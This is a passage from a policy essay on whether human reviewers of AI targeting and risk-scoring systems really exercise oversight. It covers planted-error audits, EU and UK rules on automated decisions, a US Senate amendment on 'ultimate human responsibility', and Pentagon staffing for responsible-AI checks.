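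|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Twenty-eight planted errors is the smallest number that keeps both risks below 5%. If a reviewer handles 60 cases a day and one in 50 is planted, collecting that many would take a little over 23 working days. A reviewer who caught 20 of the 28 would pass, but the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 53% to 85%. Comparing two reviewers whose rates are both unknown takes about 39 planted errors each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% rate and an 80% rate. The auditor also needs cases known to be correct to measure *f*.

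The choice of planted errors matters at least as much as their number. If an auditor had planted women's names and civilian men among B.'s targets, he would probably have caught nearly all the women's names, but he would have caught the civilian men only by luck. A test of targeting staff after Minab would have to include buildings with outdated records, where the contrary evidence can be found only by checking other sources.

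If a test uses a false target, someone has to withdraw it before anyone fires at it, and failing to do so could kill people. Courts cannot slip an invented defendant into a real hearing, so judges would have to review test files separately, knowing that someone is watching. Validators in a prison system would be easier to test because they work from files.

### Publishing the results

Outsiders gain little from a measurement of *d* if the result stays secret. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration within days. With three catches in 70, the true detection rate for such attempts was probably between 1% and 12%, so even a small test could show that the checkpoints were failing badly.

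Auditors of targeting or risk scores would need to publish *d* and *f* together, with separate figures for grave and ordinary errors. They should also disclose who chose the planted cases, since an agency that grades its own staff has a reason to plant easy ones. Armed forces can fairly object that publishing details would help an enemy learn which deceptions work. They could give the details to a legislative committee and publish only an overall rate, though the public would then have to trust the committee's judgment of how hard the test was.

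### Legal tests of real involvement

European and British law treat decisions made solely by machines more strictly than decisions in which a person takes part, so courts need a way to tell when a person's involvement is only nominal. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a low score. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced the score, but SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender could not explain the score.

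The Court's test is how much the score influenced the outcome, regardless of who signed the form, and the ruling places duties on the organisation that supplies the score. This test is better than counting signatures, but it does not separate ratification from careful agreement, since a lender who had checked every score might also draw strongly on it. The ruling also leaves open the position of prisoners scored by RisCanvi, because a separate directive governs data used in policing and criminal penalties. That directive has a similar rule on automated decisions, but the Court did not rule on it.

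Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The same test applies to the police, so a force could not escape it simply by having an officer confirm every score. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations which cases count. If the involvement was not meaningful, the person has rights to be told about the decision, to contest it and to have a human intervene, but the decision is usually still lawful. The human who intervenes could also just approve the decision.

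Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It prescribes a review procedure only for identifying people by biometrics such as their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police if they consider it disproportionate. The Article does not set a minimum share of the system's errors that overseers must catch.

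These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a European version of Lavender or Maven.

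### Senator Kelly's amendment

Congress may set a statutory test for American targeting. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a measure from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, to its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The committee then sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Kelly voted against the full bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

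Senator Mark Kelly's measure centres on "ultimate human responsibility", which his stand-alone bill, published on govinfo, defines as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". That person must be able to understand, through training and suitable design, the context in which the weapon operates, and to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force. His office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* adds compliance with American and international law.

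The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and takes substantial portions from Kelly's. Systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise ultimate human responsibility, give them adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

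The Pentagon's current directive covers only weapon systems, so extending such rules to decision-support software would close a gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have paid such software little attention. An analyst quoted in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reads the proposed language as requiring some governance of the systems used to plan strikes in Iran.

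But nearly all of this concerns what a commander can do. The reported wording doesn't require the reviewer to open the evidence behind a particular target, consult a second source or spend any minimum time. The officers who approved the Minab strike could presumably have stopped it, and with suitable training they might have met Kelly's definition in full. The record-keeping duty looks more useful, because investigators could see what the software had displayed and why a site ranked highly. A repository of failures would help less with measuring *d*, since it would contain only errors that someone had discovered.

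The amendment had apparently not become law as of early December 2026. In July the Senate failed to open debate on its bill, by 50 votes to 46, and eight days later the House passed a separate version by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill, and called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The spending deadline was 11 December. Negotiators could still drop or rewrite Kelly's wording.

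### Staff to run the checks

Even a well-drafted rule needs people to train reviewers, test the software and examine the records. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report describes the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose duties include testing and monitoring. The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI.

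That division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter.

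GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Filling the vacant posts would not by itself give a targeting officer more time, because those staff do not approve strikes. But someone would need to measure a system's detection rate while monitoring it after deployment, and an office of three could hardly do that across the department. The Senate draft would give more testing work to another Pentagon office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

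### The cost of slowing down

Most of these measures take time, and critics of strict review say that delays in war get people killed. A missile launcher may fire while an officer looks for a second source, and an army that waits for a committee may lose to a faster enemy. The objection is strong for targets that move or are about to attack, which is presumably why the House bill exempts missile defence.

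An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed. By its calculation, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. It proposes redesigning oversight rather than abandoning it. It recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay human, and that they use AI to improve the review as well as to find targets. Software could show a commander relevant precedents or the concerns of allies, and a second system could act as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

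The article's best example is a commander whom an army may legally kill, but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. A legal adviser can say whether the strike is allowed, but deciding whether it is wise requires a judgment about how much the talks are worth, which faster data processing can't provide.

Eighty-six seconds is the interval between strikes, not the time each reviewer has, because many people can review targets at once. The choice is therefore less stark than the figure makes it look. Spending thirty minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 42 people working one twelve-hour shift. That many qualified people may be hard to find, given the decline in targeting as a career that Shanahan described, but that is more a staffing problem than a speed problem. The school at Minab was also a fixed building, so a day's delay in striking it would have harmed the campaign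 very little.

The proposal for an AI red team is harder to assess, because the article reports no test of one. It acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, that officers may defer to the checking system as readily as to the first one, and that studying a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. If both systems draw on the same outdated database, the second will also clear the school as a target. Centcom's new software checks for anomalies, which followed Minab, are a modest version of the idea, and planting errors would be a good way to test them.
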